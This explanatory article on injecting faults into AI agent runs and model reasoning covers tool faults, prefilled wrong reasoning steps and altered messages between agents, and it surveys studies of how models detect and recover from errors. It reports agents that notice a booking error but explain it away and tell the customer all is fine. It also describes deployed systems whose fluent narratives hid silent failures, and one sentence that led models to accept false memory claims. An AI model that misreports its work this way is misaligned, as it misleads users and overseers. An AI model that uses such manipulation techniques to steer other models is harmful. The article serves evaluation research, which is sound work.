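# Injecting faults into AI agent runs to measure recovery

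## How a fault is injected into an agent run

Fault injection means deliberately causing an error in a system to see how it responds. Engineers have long done this to computer hardware and large web services, and researchers now do it to AI agents. An agent here is a language model or a robot's control program that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and sees the result. The experimenter introduces a fault partway through a run, then records whether the agent notices it and whether it repairs the damage. The recovery rate is the share of these runs in which the agent recovers, although studies differ on what should count as recovery.

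### The agent loop

For example, a customer might ask an airline's AI support agent to move a flight from Thursday to Friday. The agent can reach the airline's database only through tools, which are functions it can ask a surrounding program to run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind, with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a second language model playing the customer. The tool names below come from its successor, τ²-bench, as listed in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026).

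In a normal run, the agent calls `get_reservation_details` and receives the flight, date and cabin class. It then calls `search_direct_flight` for Friday and receives a list of flights with prices. It offers one to the customer, who agrees. The agent calls `update_reservation_flights`, which writes the new flight to the database, and tells the customer that the change is done. According to Iannillo's *ChaosLLM*, the loop ends when the agent decides that it has enough information and that no further call is worth making. Because the model makes this decision, the run can end despite an error that the model has missed.

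The harness is the program around the model. It passes observations to the model, executes the model's tool calls and enforces a step limit. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, actions and tool results. The end state is the condition of the environment after the run. What the agent says in the trajectory can differ from the end state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight agent whose last message says a flight is booked, where the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

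### Where a fault can enter

An experimenter can interfere with every part of this loop.

| Place | What the experimenter changes | In the booking run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's reasoning | Text in the model's context that looks like its own earlier thinking | A planted line of reasoning: the ticket allows free changes, so there is no fare difference to mention |
| Its past actions | The record of earlier calls, with the database altered to match | The history already contains an update call that booked Saturday |
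| A tool's result | The value that comes back, or an error in its place | The search gives $120 for a seat that costs $210 |
| A tool's availability | The list of tools, or the names of a tool's parameters | `update_reservation_flights` vanishes from the list |
| The environment's state | The world behind the tools | Another customer takes the last Friday seat after the search |
| Messages between agents | The content, number or recipient of a message | A second agent checks the fare rules, and its answer arrives altered |

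A prefill is text that the experimenter writes and places in the context as if the model had produced it. Experimenters usually use prefills to inject faults in the first two places, but models can sometimes tell that someone else wrote the text.

Where the fault is injected determines what evidence the agent has. If a search returns a false fare, the database still holds the true one, and a second search would return it. If a booking for Saturday is planted, the history and the database agree, and only the customer's original request contradicts them. If another customer takes the last seat, the tool results the agent saw were true but are now out of date, as when someone moves the cup a robot is reaching for. A low recovery rate in one of these set-ups is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent would recover in the others.

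Faults can also be loud or quiet, terms taken from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026). A loud fault produces an explicit error message, such as when the search times out or the update tool rejects a parameter that it accepted yesterday. A quiet fault returns a result with the right form but the wrong content, like the $120 fare. Loudness doesn't determine severity. A timeout that clears on the second attempt delays the run by a few seconds, but if nobody checks a wrong fare, the agent promises it to the customer.

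### Why natural errors do not suffice

Ordinary logs contain real errors, but these make poor experiments because they vary from run to run. One run goes wrong in its second step and another in its ninth, so a comparison between two models mixes their skill at recovery with luck in which errors they met. A strong model also makes fewer errors to study, and the ones that remain are probably those it is worst at noticing.

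The cause is often unknown as well. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that in multi-agent systems, one agent's mistake can spread through the others and surface far from where it began. Tracing it back takes an expert, so the hand-labelled collections the paper cites are small, with 184 annotated errors in one and 148 trajectories in another. Failures in deployed systems can be even harder to trace. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incidents in one continuously operating agent system and reports silent failures that stayed hidden for weeks, partly because the system kept producing fluent, plausible text about its work.

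Finally, a natural error has no matched clean run, meaning a run of the same agent on the same task with no fault. If the booking agent misreads a date and the task fails, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded otherwise. In *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (1997), Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer made a similar case for computer hardware, arguing that failures in the field are hard to recreate and that field conditions vary so widely that they cast doubt on the statistics. They also said that fault injection is "suitable for studying emulated faults only" and cannot show how often a system will fail in use.

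### One injection, step by step

The experimenter begins with a run that works. Kong and colleagues set their agents' model to temperature 0 (temperature controls the randomness of its output), fix the random seed, and keep only the tasks that the agents then solve. If one of these tasks fails after a fault is injected, they attribute the failure to the fault. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, hold the tools constant instead. Their software records every tool response in the clean run, indexed by the tool, the arguments and the position of the call, and replays these responses in a second run with exactly one changed. Kraishan keeps the randomness, running every condition twice at temperature 1.0, and compares each model's faulted runs with its clean ones.

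The tester then chooses which step to fault. In the booking run, a fault before the update call can disrupt only the agent's plan, whereas a fault in the update itself puts a wrong reservation into the database that somebody then has to undo. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) specifies these choices in a fault plan for each of its 6,800 simulated tasks. A plan can trigger a fault on a particular tool, on the *n*th call, on a pattern in the arguments, or with a certain probability drawn from a seeded random stream. Rerunning a task with the same seed reproduces the simulator and the fault rules, so a team can change its agent's retry logic and test it under identical conditions. The seed does not control the agent, however. The benchmark's own baselines are rule-based programs, but a language model with random sampling could take a different path through the same episode and meet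 the fault at a different point or not at all.

A timing rule can also trigger a fault earlier in the run than its wording suggests. Kraishan's fault fires on the first eligible call at or after step ⌊*T*/2⌋, where *T* is the number of customer turns in the task. A typical task had five turns and seven tool calls, so the window opened at step 2, before the middle of the run. Of the faults, 42.1% fired at step 1 or 2, when the agents had done little work that a fault could spoil.

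The third step is to inject the fault, and for tools a thin wrapper is enough. Iannillo's wrapper acts where the model's request becomes a real function call and doesn't change the agent's prompts, memory or control loop. To produce a quiet fault, Kraishan's wrapper lets the call go through and then alters the answer by rule. It changes a number by 20 to 60 percent, drops an element from a list or replaces a field. The $120 fare is about 43 percent below the true one, so the first of these changes could produce it.

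Simple rules cannot produce a convincing mistake in reasoning, so Kong and colleagues use a second language model, which they call the manipulator. It receives an injection plan that names a target agent and one or more kinds of error from a list of 14, which other researchers derived from more than 150 real failures. It then either alters the agent's input or replaces its output. The resulting error fits the task, such as an infinite loop in a programming problem or a plausible miscalculation in a mathematical one. The plan also serves as the label, so the experimenter knows which agent erred and how without reading the trajectory. However, the label covers only the errors the manipulator inserted, not any new mistakes that other agents make in response.

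Injecting faults between agents requires additional techniques. Suppose the airline splits the work between one agent that reads the fare rules and another that makes the booking. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) define 15 types of fault for such systems and insert them in three ways. First, they rewrite instructions before the run starts, for example by telling the booking agent to accept everything the rules agent sends as absolute truth. Second, they intercept an agent's output on its way to another agent or a tool and change it. They use a language model for changes that require understanding, and ordinary code for changes such as cutting off part of the history or breaking the format of a call. Third, they leave the content of a message unchanged but alter its delivery, so that it returns to its sender, arrives many times, or goes to agents that have no use for it. The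 instruction to trust blindly is an awkward case because an agent can recover only by disobeying it. In one of the systems they tested, the weaker of two models did better under this fault because it tended to ignore the instruction.

The experimenter then has to check that the fault fired and that nothing else changed. Kraishan runs a self-test on every task beforehand, which confirms that clean runs never contain a fault, that each fault fires exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that a corrupted answer keeps its data type and leaves the underlying database untouched. Whether a fault fires in a trial still depends on what the agent does. Timeouts fired in 99% of their trials, but the missing-tool fault fired in only 71%, because it fires only if the agent requests one particular tool. Kraishan excludes the trials in which nothing fired, which leaves 1,694 of 1,920. The exclusion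 is reasonable, since an agent cannot recover from a fault it never encountered, but it also means that the agent's behaviour partly determines which trials count.

After the harness injects the fault, the agent continues its run, and its options depend on how long the fault lasts. In Kraishan's design, the tools work normally after a single failure, so a plain retry can succeed. In Iannillo's, they stay broken for the whole run, so the agent has to find another way or do without them. In the booking example, an agent does well under the first design if it searches again, and under the second if it stops trusting the search. AgentCheck keeps returning stored responses as long as the agent makes the same calls as in the clean run. Once the agent departs from those calls, its new calls go to the live tools.

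The last step is to score the run. Yao and colleagues write each task so that only one final database is correct. A run passes only if it ends with that database and the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. Sigdel and Baral measure *S*(*k*), the share of tasks that an agent solves with at most *k* tool calls, so that an agent cannot score well by retrying endlessly. Jia and colleagues divide the number of tasks that a system still solves under a fault by the number it solved without one.

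Unlike all of these, Aegis ends by keeping only the runs that the injected error caused to fail, because Kong and colleagues want examples of failure for training error-finding models. Their 9,533 trajectories therefore can't be used to estimate a recovery rate, although the same method would yield one if they also kept the runs that succeeded despite the error.

### Detection, acknowledgement and repair

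Comparing databases gives one verdict for the whole run, but different agent behaviors can produce the same verdict. In the example of the planted Saturday booking, suppose the agent looks up the reservation again before closing the conversation and notes in its reasoning that the customer asked for Friday. It decides that the mismatch is probably a display problem and tells the customer that everything is in order, so the customer will arrive at the airport a day early. The agent has detected the fault, meaning that its words or next actions show it treated something as wrong. It has also acknowledged the error, at least in its reasoning, but has not repaired it.

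A second agent looks up the same record, calls `update_reservation_flights` with the Friday flight and writes, "You are booked on Friday." This fully repairs the error in the database and shows that the agent detected it. But the agent never acknowledges the error, so a customer who finds two fare adjustments on a credit card will have no explanation for them. The database check passes this run and fails the first one.

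An agent can also repair a fault without detecting it. For example, an agent that routinely sends its update call twice would overwrite the Saturday booking without noticing it.

Jia and colleagues measure some of these stages separately by counting runs. Suppose they inject a fault into 100 runs, and in 60 of them the system detects an abnormality and responds to it. Of those 60, it fixes the immediate error in 45 and finishes the task in 36. The occurrence rate is then 60/100, the local success rate 45/60 and the final success rate 36/60. The gap between the last two rates comes from runs in which the system fixed the error too late or too narrowly to save the task. The agent that saw the Saturday booking and explained it away would not count towards the 60, because the system must respond to the abnormality as well as notice it.

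Judging what an agent says is harder than comparing databases. Kraishan uses a language model as judge and shows it one tool call, the result and what the agent said next, without indicating whether a fault was present. The judge first chose among three labels: no reaction, acknowledgement, and an anomaly that the agent noticed and explained away. Its agreement with a human coder was only 0.47, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 at perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the judge only had to decide whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Mazumder and Lia had two people label detection, recovery and the communication of uncertainty. The two agreed most on recovery (0.85) and least on communicated uncertainty (0.66).

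Studies also differ in which stage counts as a pass. In AgentCheck, an agent passes a timeout scenario if it acknowledges the failure and makes nothing up, even if it doesn't finish the task. The same run would fail a database check, so two recovery rates are comparable only if they are based on comparable criteria.

### Origins in dependable computing

The method comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies whether machines keep working when parts of them fail. The set-up that Hsueh and colleagues described would work for a booking agent almost unchanged: a workload generator gives the system something to do, an injector introduces the fault, a monitor tracks the effects and a controller runs the experiment. Engineers often injected faults physically, by fixing probes to the pins of a chip or exposing a processor to heavy-ion radiation. Cheaper software tools flipped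 bits in memory when a timer ran out or the program reached a chosen instruction. Engineers wanted to measure how many faults the machine's detection and recovery mechanisms caught, and they were already worried about faults that went unnoticed. Experiments with one tool, Xception, showed that up to 73 percent of the faults injected into certain processor units led to undetected wrong results.

Netflix later brought the idea to live web services. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly selected virtual machines during working hours so that engineers would build services able to survive the loss. A full experiment splits users into a control group and a group whose requests to some service fail, then compares the groups on a steady measure of health, such as the number of video streams that start each second. Conventional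 software, as Kraishan puts it, has no awareness to measure, whereas an agent describes its situation in its output. A researcher can therefore score whether an agent notices a fault separately from whether it recovers, and can also catch an agent that reports a problem where none exists. Unlike a chip, an agent also reads its own earlier reasoning before it acts, so an experimenter can inject a fault by writing a mistake into that reasoning.

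## Planting a wrong step in a model's reasoning

The simplest form of fault injection needs no tools or environment. An experimenter uses a prefill to put a wrong step into a model's own answer or reasoning, then checks whether the model still reaches the right answer. Lanham and colleagues made such edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to study whether a model's conclusion depends on its stated reasoning. Later researchers used the same edit to test recovery.

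The planted error can be very small. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the user asks for 1 + 1 and the experimenter starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3." The model adds nothing and ends its turn. If the experimenter puts the same wrong answer in the user's message instead, the model corrects it to 2. The model can evidently do the sum, so ignorance doesn't explain why it left the error in its own reply.

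### The same error from the model and from the user

Tsui built three datasets for this comparison. Each sample goes to the model twice, once with the error at the start of the model's own reply and once with the error in the user's message, and the wording of the question and the error stays the same. A second model judges whether the final answer is right. The table gives averages over 14 open models, none of which were reasoning models (models trained to think at length before they answer).

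| Dataset | Samples | Planted error | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in model's reply | Correct, error in model's reply plus "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCLI5 | 286 | A wrong answer to a trivial question, such as which letter follows A | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | One mistake that GPT-4.1 wrote into the solution of a multi-step maths problem | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
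| PRM800K-SC | 448 | A real mistake from a model's solution to a harder maths problem | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui summarises the gap in a number called the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means it makes no difference whether the error is in the user's message or the model's own reply, and a value of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. On SCLI5, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer in 99.7% of samples when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply, which gives a blind spot of 0.572. The average blind spot for the 14 open models across all three datasets was 0.645. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.414 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.525. Tsui could test few closed models because outsiders can't write the start of a reply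 for most of them.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large for a weak model even when the gap in accuracy is small. Llama-3.1-8B solved 18.1% of the PRM800K-SC samples with the error in the user's message and 2.0% with the error in its own reply. That 16-point gap gives a blind spot of 89%, while Claude Sonnet 4's 57-point gap on SCLI5 gives one of 57%. The two accuracies are more informative than the blind spot alone.

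The design also confounds the speaker with the position in the conversation. A user's message always calls for a new reply, but a reply that reads "The answer is 3." is already complete, so the model can stop there. Tsui acknowledges this confound and limits the claim to "conversational role" rather than authorship.

The blind spot is also weak evidence of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as a user's errors. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. In the other cases, we can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity, but the model might never have made them itself.

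### Why the correction does not start

Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait", some ordinary models came close to their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy across the three datasets rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models evidently had the ability to correct these errors but needed a cue to use it. However, every sample contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

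Tsui attributes this to training data that contain few examples of correction. In five common collections of example conversations, the median response contains no correction markers (words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm"), and even the 95th percentile is 1. Two collections written by reasoning models have medians of 30 and 170. People who write example answers for training usually produce a clean final version, so their answers rarely include a mistake followed by a correction.

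To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over 5,306 reasoning traces that contain corrections, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy with the error in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Over 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting rather than more arithmetic. Part of the reduction occurred because accuracy with the error in the user's message fell on two of the three datasets, which shrinks the ratio, but accuracy with the error in the model's own reply rose by much more.

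Tsui also examined the internal activations of two small models. The method compares a model's activations at the last word of an error when the error is its own and when it is the user's. The average difference gives a direction in activation space, which the experimenter can subtract while the model reads its own error. At a moderate strength, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. So the model's representation of who is speaking influences whether it corrects the error, but doesn't fully explain it, because accuracy was 65.2% when the user made the error. "Wait" also hardly moves the activations along this direction, so it must work mostly through another mechanism.

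### Moving the wrong claim to another role

Models receive their context as a series of messages labelled as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much these labels matter. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's thinking and let it continue for two turns. They kept only the problems on which the model failed to correct the claim, 30 for each combination of model and subject. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a tool's response or an entry in the model's memory, while leaving the original in its thinking.

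A run counted as a success if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. On mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B never did so when it received only the instruction to audit. Its success rate was 60.0% when a user's message repeated the claim, 86.7% when a memory entry did, and only 3.3% when a tool did. At least one label produced a statistically significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations (9 after correcting for multiple comparisons). In the other two, the models already identified the error in at least two thirds of runs without any copy.

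Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. Qwen2.5-72B named the error in 16.7% of runs with no copy, 23.3% with a second copy in its own thinking, 43.3% with a copy in a user's message and 70.0% with a memory entry. But the memory entry's system role explains less of the 70.0% than the paper's summary suggests. When Chen and colleagues kept that role but replaced the word "memory" with a meaningless tag, the rate fell to 30.0%, about the same as with a copy in plain brackets. The word "memory" therefore accounts for much of the increase, perhaps because it marks the claim as a record that the model can check.

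Chen and colleagues also scored the final answers and found that the labels made no significant difference. With only the instruction to audit, Qwen2.5-72B reached the right answer in 76.7% of runs and Llama-3.3-70B in 70.0%. With the memory entry, the figures were 80.0% and 56.7%. The models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one, so a new label made them acknowledge the error more often but not correct it more often. This is compatible with the large gap Tsui found in final answers, since an instruction to audit probably acts much like "Wait" and keeps the model working.

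The label also matters in the opposite direction. On problems it normally solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim in 83.3% of runs when the claim appeared in its own thinking, but in at most 3.3% when the same claim came from an outside role. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised the outside-role rate to 70.0%. The study appeared in June 2026 but tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so its percentages may not hold for newer ones.

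### Wrong first steps in the thinking of reasoning models

Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot in Tsui's tests, as one would expect from their training data. Results on harder problems are less reassuring. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaBoR, a benchmark of 53 competition mathematics problems, each with a faulty opening to the model's thinking. The planted openings average 1,355 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far longer than a single wrong sum.

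To produce flawed openings, Liao and colleagues had a small reasoning model start each of 100 problems up to eight times, and stopped it when it wrote "Alternatively", which often signals a change of approach. This gave 667 openings. They discarded those from which the model could already give the right answer, then those from which either of two small models could still recover. They then picked one opening at random for each remaining problem. In one of the surviving openings, the model subtracts two lengths that it should have added.

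This filter selects openings that led small models to fail, but those openings don't necessarily contain an error. Liao and colleagues annotated only two of the 53 by hand. For one of these, they list two "mistakes", one of which is an unnecessarily abstract way of describing the problem. Some of the other openings may also be unpromising rather than wrong.

Liao and colleagues then gave eight open reasoning models each problem with and without the planted opening.

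| Model | Loss of accuracy with the faulty opening |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.7 points |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 9.4 points |
| Light-R1-32B-DS | 9.5 points |
| Largest loss among the eight | 11.4 points |

Skywork-OR1 and Light-R1 are further-trained versions of the DeepSeek model in the table. They solved more problems than it did from a clean start, but their scores fell more when the opening was faulty. Each of the 53 problems counts for 1.9 points, so the drops of 3.7 and 9.5 points correspond to about two and five problems. This is weak evidence that the extra training made the models worse at recovering.

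The same test could not be run on closed models because their interfaces generally accept the planted opening only in the user's message, not inside the tags that mark the model's thinking. Liao and colleagues tried asking o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to treat the text as their own reasoning, but recommend against this format because the results differed from the main pattern. Where the error appears matters because models correct it much more readily when it comes from the user, as Tsui's results show.

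Another test in the same paper had a much larger effect. Liao and colleagues planted a complete solution as the first step of the model's thinking, either correct or with only the final number changed by 1 or 10. In one example, the solution ends by adding 100 and 13, and the altered version gives 103 instead of 113. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer in 94.8% of runs with the correct solution and in 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. These drops exaggerate the damage because the correct solution gives the model the answer, which it wouldn't have when working alone. Even so, both models usually failed to fix an addition that they could surely do, although the word "Alternatively" followed the planted solution as a cue to reconsider.

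In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) ran a similar test on two models that reason about images. A separate language model chose an influential step in the first half of the original reasoning and made it wrong, and the model being tested then continued from the altered step. Accuracy fell to about 25%, which they describe as the level of random guessing. They also counted "aha moments", continuations containing a word such as "wait", "however" or "check". On the 1,000 questions of MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, the results were as follows.

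| Model | Main training method | Runs with an "aha moment" | Share of those runs with the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VL-Rethinker | Reinforcement learning | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| LLaVA-CoT | Imitation of worked examples | 10.4% | 27.9% |

Ding and Zhang summarise this as self-correction in fewer than 10% of samples, though LLaVA-CoT's rate was slightly above that. Multiplying the columns shows that only about 6% of VL-Rethinker's runs and 3% of LLaVA-CoT's both contained such a word and ended correctly. If overall accuracy was near 25%, most correct answers came from runs without any sign of reflection. Some may be lucky guesses, and others may be silent repairs like those Chen and colleagues observed, which a word search would miss.

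### A history full of errors

In a long task, a model's context can accumulate many of its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether these mistakes make new ones more likely. They deliberately chose a simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model is given one word, adds its number to a running total, and reports the total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

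If a model succeeded at each step independently with probability *p*, it would complete *t* steps without an error with probability *p*^*t*. At *p* = 0.99, half of all runs would contain an error by step 69. Even the best model in this first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs went on.

The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than on turn 1 even with an error-free history, length contributes to the decline. If accuracy falls further as the share of planted errors rises, the errors contribute too. They count a turn as correct if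 the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the experiment measures whether old mistakes lead to new ones, not whether a model goes back and repairs them.

For models that answered without thinking first, accuracy at turn 100 fell consistently as the share of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and with an error-free history, very large ones such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose, and Sinha and colleagues report that the effect grows with model size. They suggest that this follows from how models learn to predict text. After a long series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

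Thinking removed the effect in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. With thinking switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not achieve this. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations but don't determine which applies. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to pursue the right answer rather than continue the pattern, or it may help that the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so that each turn starts afresh. The thinking didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which suggests that the models avoided the errors by ignoring them rather than by noticing them. An agent that has booked the wrong flight can't ignore its mistake, because the booking has already changed the database.

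Two other remedies had mixed results. Telling models to recheck the total on every turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Showing a model only its most recent turns improved accuracy, but this works because the running total contains everything the next step needs. An agent's most recent turns rarely do.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled it, typically because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These figures are rough, since they come from reading annotations by hand. An agent might also repeat a failed action simply because it can't find a better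 one, and there are no matched clean runs to distinguish this from self-conditioning.

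## Tools that report an error and tools that return a wrong value

Tsui found that models correct a user's mistakes far more often than their own. A tool's mistakes also come from outside the model, but whether an agent notices them depends heavily on whether the tool reports an error. Kraishan measured this by injecting faults with and without error messages into the same tasks, using the same models.

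### Four faults in 24 tasks

The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of how well language models use tools. In its multi-turn tasks, a user makes several requests in a row, and the agent works in a simulated environment such as a file system, a trading service or a car's controls. Each environment keeps its own state, so an experimenter can check what the agent changed. Kraishan started from 400 tasks and kept the 312 that ran locally, had three to ten user turns and came with a working solution. The experiment uses a balanced sample of 24 of these, chosen before any trial ran.

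Each trial contains at most one fault. In the three loud faults, a tool times out, disappears from the list of tools, or rejects a parameter as if the parameter's name had changed. The quiet fault is an altered value in an otherwise normal result.

Like the false fare in the booking example, the altered value changes only what the agent reads. If the agent asks for a car's fuel level and the wrapper turns 10 gallons into 14, the simulated car still has 10 gallons. If the call also changes the environment, for example by locking the car's doors, that change happens as usual. Since each fault occurs only once and leaves no change half-finished, the agent can still reach the state it would have reached without the fault.

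The renamed parameter, like the missing tool, can fire only if the agent calls one particular tool. Kraishan takes that tool from the benchmark's solution to the task, but an agent may try a different approach or stop before it needs the tool. The renamed parameter therefore fired in 74% of trials, close to the missing tool's 71%, whereas the altered value fired in 97%. The missing tool and the renamed parameter also fired later, at a median of step 5 rather than step 2, so the fairest comparison is between the timeout and the altered value.

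The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an instruct model, which answers without a separate thinking phase. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two versions of Qwen3. Each model ran the 24 tasks twice under each of the five conditions, for 240 trials per model. The Claude pair then repeated the full set with an extra line in the prompt, which brought the total across all models to 1,920 trials. Each trial allowed at most 15 tool calls.

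### Detection with and without an error message

The detection rates below use the judge's yes-or-no label. For clean runs, the judge sees a call from the middle of the run.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | 95% interval | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% | 306 |
| Altered value | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% | 374 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 86.3–95.4% | 284 |
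| Missing tool | 91.2% | 86.5–95.2% | 273 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 88.0–94.5% | 379 |

The three loud faults call for different responses (a retry, a new plan, a corrected call), yet agents noticed them about equally often, in 91.3% of trials overall. An agent only has to read the error message to notice a loud fault, but to notice an altered value it has to compare the result with something else it knows, such as that a fuel level can't exceed the size of the tank or that a list was longer a moment ago. Sometimes the agent has nothing to compare it with. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same fault although only one ever shows the agent the true value.

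The 26.8% in clean runs covers only calls that succeeded. The simulated environments also produce their own errors, such as failed logins, and agents acknowledged those 90% of the time, about as often as they acknowledged the injected loud faults. Since agents sometimes complain about correct results, the 58.8% for altered values probably includes some complaints that the alteration did not cause.

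The judge's kappa of 0.69 comes from a comparison with a single human coder. Also, if an agent notices a problem but writes nothing about it, the judge counts the problem as unnoticed. Such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points, but they could affect the smaller differences between models.

### Recovery compared with a clean run

To score recovery, Kraishan compares the environment's end state with the end state of a clean run. Let *S* be the end state of the faulted run and *R* that of the reference run. Each consists of fields, such as the fuel level or the list of open orders. Their agreement is the share of the reference run's fields that have the same value in both:

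*A*(*S*, *R*) = (number of fields *f* in *R* with *S*[*f*] = *R*[*f*]) ÷ (number of fields in *R*)

The reference is a clean run *C* by the same model on the same task, and only perfect agreement counts:

recovered = 1 if *A*(*S*, *C*) = 1, and 0 otherwise

A run that matches four fields out of five has an agreement of 0.8 and counts as a failure to recover. Because each faulted run is compared with the same model's clean run, a weak model isn't penalised for tasks it could never do. But a faulted run also counts as recovered if it reproduces a wrong end state from the clean run, and as a failure if it solves the task in a different but acceptable way.

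The models ran at temperature 1.0, so even two clean runs can end differently. Kraishan therefore scored clean runs against each other and found that they matched in 63.3% of cases. The rate was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking, but 41.7% for both DeepSeek models and the Qwen3 reasoning model. A recovery rate of 60% is thus close to the rate at which clean runs match each other, though well below 100%.

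| Condition | End state matches a clean run | Three or more calls in a row to the same tool after the fault | Reached the 15-call limit | Extra steps compared with clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 63.3% | – | 23.2% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 21.4% | 24.8% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 12.5% | 29.3% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 17.6% | 31.7% | 1.85 |
| Altered value | 60.4% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 0.56 |

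Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The renamed parameter had a statistically significant effect in an analysis that adjusted for differences between models, but not in the main analysis. With 24 tasks and such variable agents, the experiment could easily miss a drop of a few points.

Kraishan attributes the missing tool's effect to its being the only fault that a retry cannot undo. This is hard to reconcile with the design, in which later calls work normally. If the tool did come back, the agents may have failed because a message that it was unavailable gave them no reason to try it again. The low rate of repeated calls after this fault fits that explanation.

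The recovery rates apply only to recovery within the limit of 15 calls. Overall, 27% of trials ended at that limit, including almost a quarter of the clean ones. Few of these agents were stuck repeating the same call, since at most 1.8% of trials under any fault contained three identical calls in a row. Most repeated calls to the same tool had different arguments.

### The right end state with the wrong answer

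Agents failed to notice 41% of altered values, yet these faults barely affected measured recovery, because the measure covers only what the agent changes in the environment. Suppose a car has 10 gallons of fuel, but the tool returns 14. If the user asks how much fuel is in the car, the agent answers 14 gallons. The answer changes nothing in the simulation, so the end state matches the clean run and the trial counts as recovered. If the user instead asks the agent to fill the 20-gallon tank, the agent adds 6 gallons rather than 10, so the end state is wrong and the score reflects the mistake.

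Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, found the same problem with a different measure, the completion of a whole workflow. They injected eight types of fault modelled on the incidents in *When Errors Become Narratives*. Among the runs where they could trace a corrupted value, it spread to later steps in roughly one in five, and about two thirds of those still passed. By contrast, recovery in the ToolMaze benchmark, whose tasks offer alternative tools, falls most under quiet faults.

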